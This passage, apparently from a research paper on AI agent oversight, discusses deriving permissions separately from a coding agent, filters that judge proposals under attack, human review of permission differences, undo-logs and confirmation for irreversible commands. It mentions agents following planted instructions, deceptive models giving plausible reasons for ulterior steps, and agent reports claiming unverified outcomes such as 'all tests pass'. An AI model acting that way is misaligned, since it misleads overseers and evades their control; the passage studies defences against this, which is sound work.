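The most direct response to a wrong or deceptive plan is to derive permissions without the agent's help. Villa and colleagues recommend a similar separation for Progent, whose policy updates may draw on text that an attacker has written. They suggest having a separate model judge each proposed update in isolation from the main agent.

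They support this with a theorem about systems in which a proposer produces results and a filter accepts or rejects them. Suppose an acceptable result must satisfy two conditions, φ₁ and φ₂. If the proposer reliably satisfies φ₂ and the filter reliably judges φ₁, even under attack, then the combination reliably satisfies both. Engineers can therefore test and improve each component separately.

However, the theorem assumes a filter that already works under attack, which is the hardest part. Villa and colleagues add that such a filter may need to be about as complex as the proposer. Noyan's small classifier avoids this difficulty because it never judges the agent's output, so it also cannot tell whether a repair contains a hidden weakness.

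A system can also compare the plan with the task. It could automatically grant the permissions that both derivations support,

U ∩ K ∩ D(t) ∩ D(p),

and send the difference, D(p) − D(t), to a person. In the issue-summary example, the difference is permission to read B, which the person can question before the assistant gets it. The intersection also removes permissions that the task might have justified but the plan does not use.

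This comparison can reveal a disagreement but not its cause. An honest assistant that needs B's settings file to repair the build produces the same difference as one that is following a planted instruction. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs independent evidence, such as the owner's record of which projects depend on each other. *Verify Before You Commit* proposes checking, before the agent acts, whether its available evidence supports its reasoning. That could catch an honest mistake, but a deceptive model might give sound reasons for a step it takes for another purpose.

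An agent can cause harm even when its permissions were granted correctly, so the outcomes of its work need review. For the build repair, a reviewer can read the changed code and run the tests independently before anyone merges the pull request. The agent's report is a poor substitute because such reports cover little of the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome, such as "all tests pass", if the log contains no action that could have verified it. Tsai and Bagdasarian propose an "undo-log" that would let users audit an agent's actions and perhaps reverse them.

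Reviewing an irreversible action afterwards cannot help, so these actions need a stricter rule. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to require confirmation for high-risk actions such as unlocking a door. In the coding sessions, only 1,148 of the 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. Requiring confirmation for these would have caused about one interruption for every five sessions, few enough for a person to examine each command properly.

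A list of destructive commands would miss disclosures, such as a routine-looking comment that contains private settings. The rule should therefore cover any message that could carry private data outside the organisation, even when the approved plan includes sending messages.
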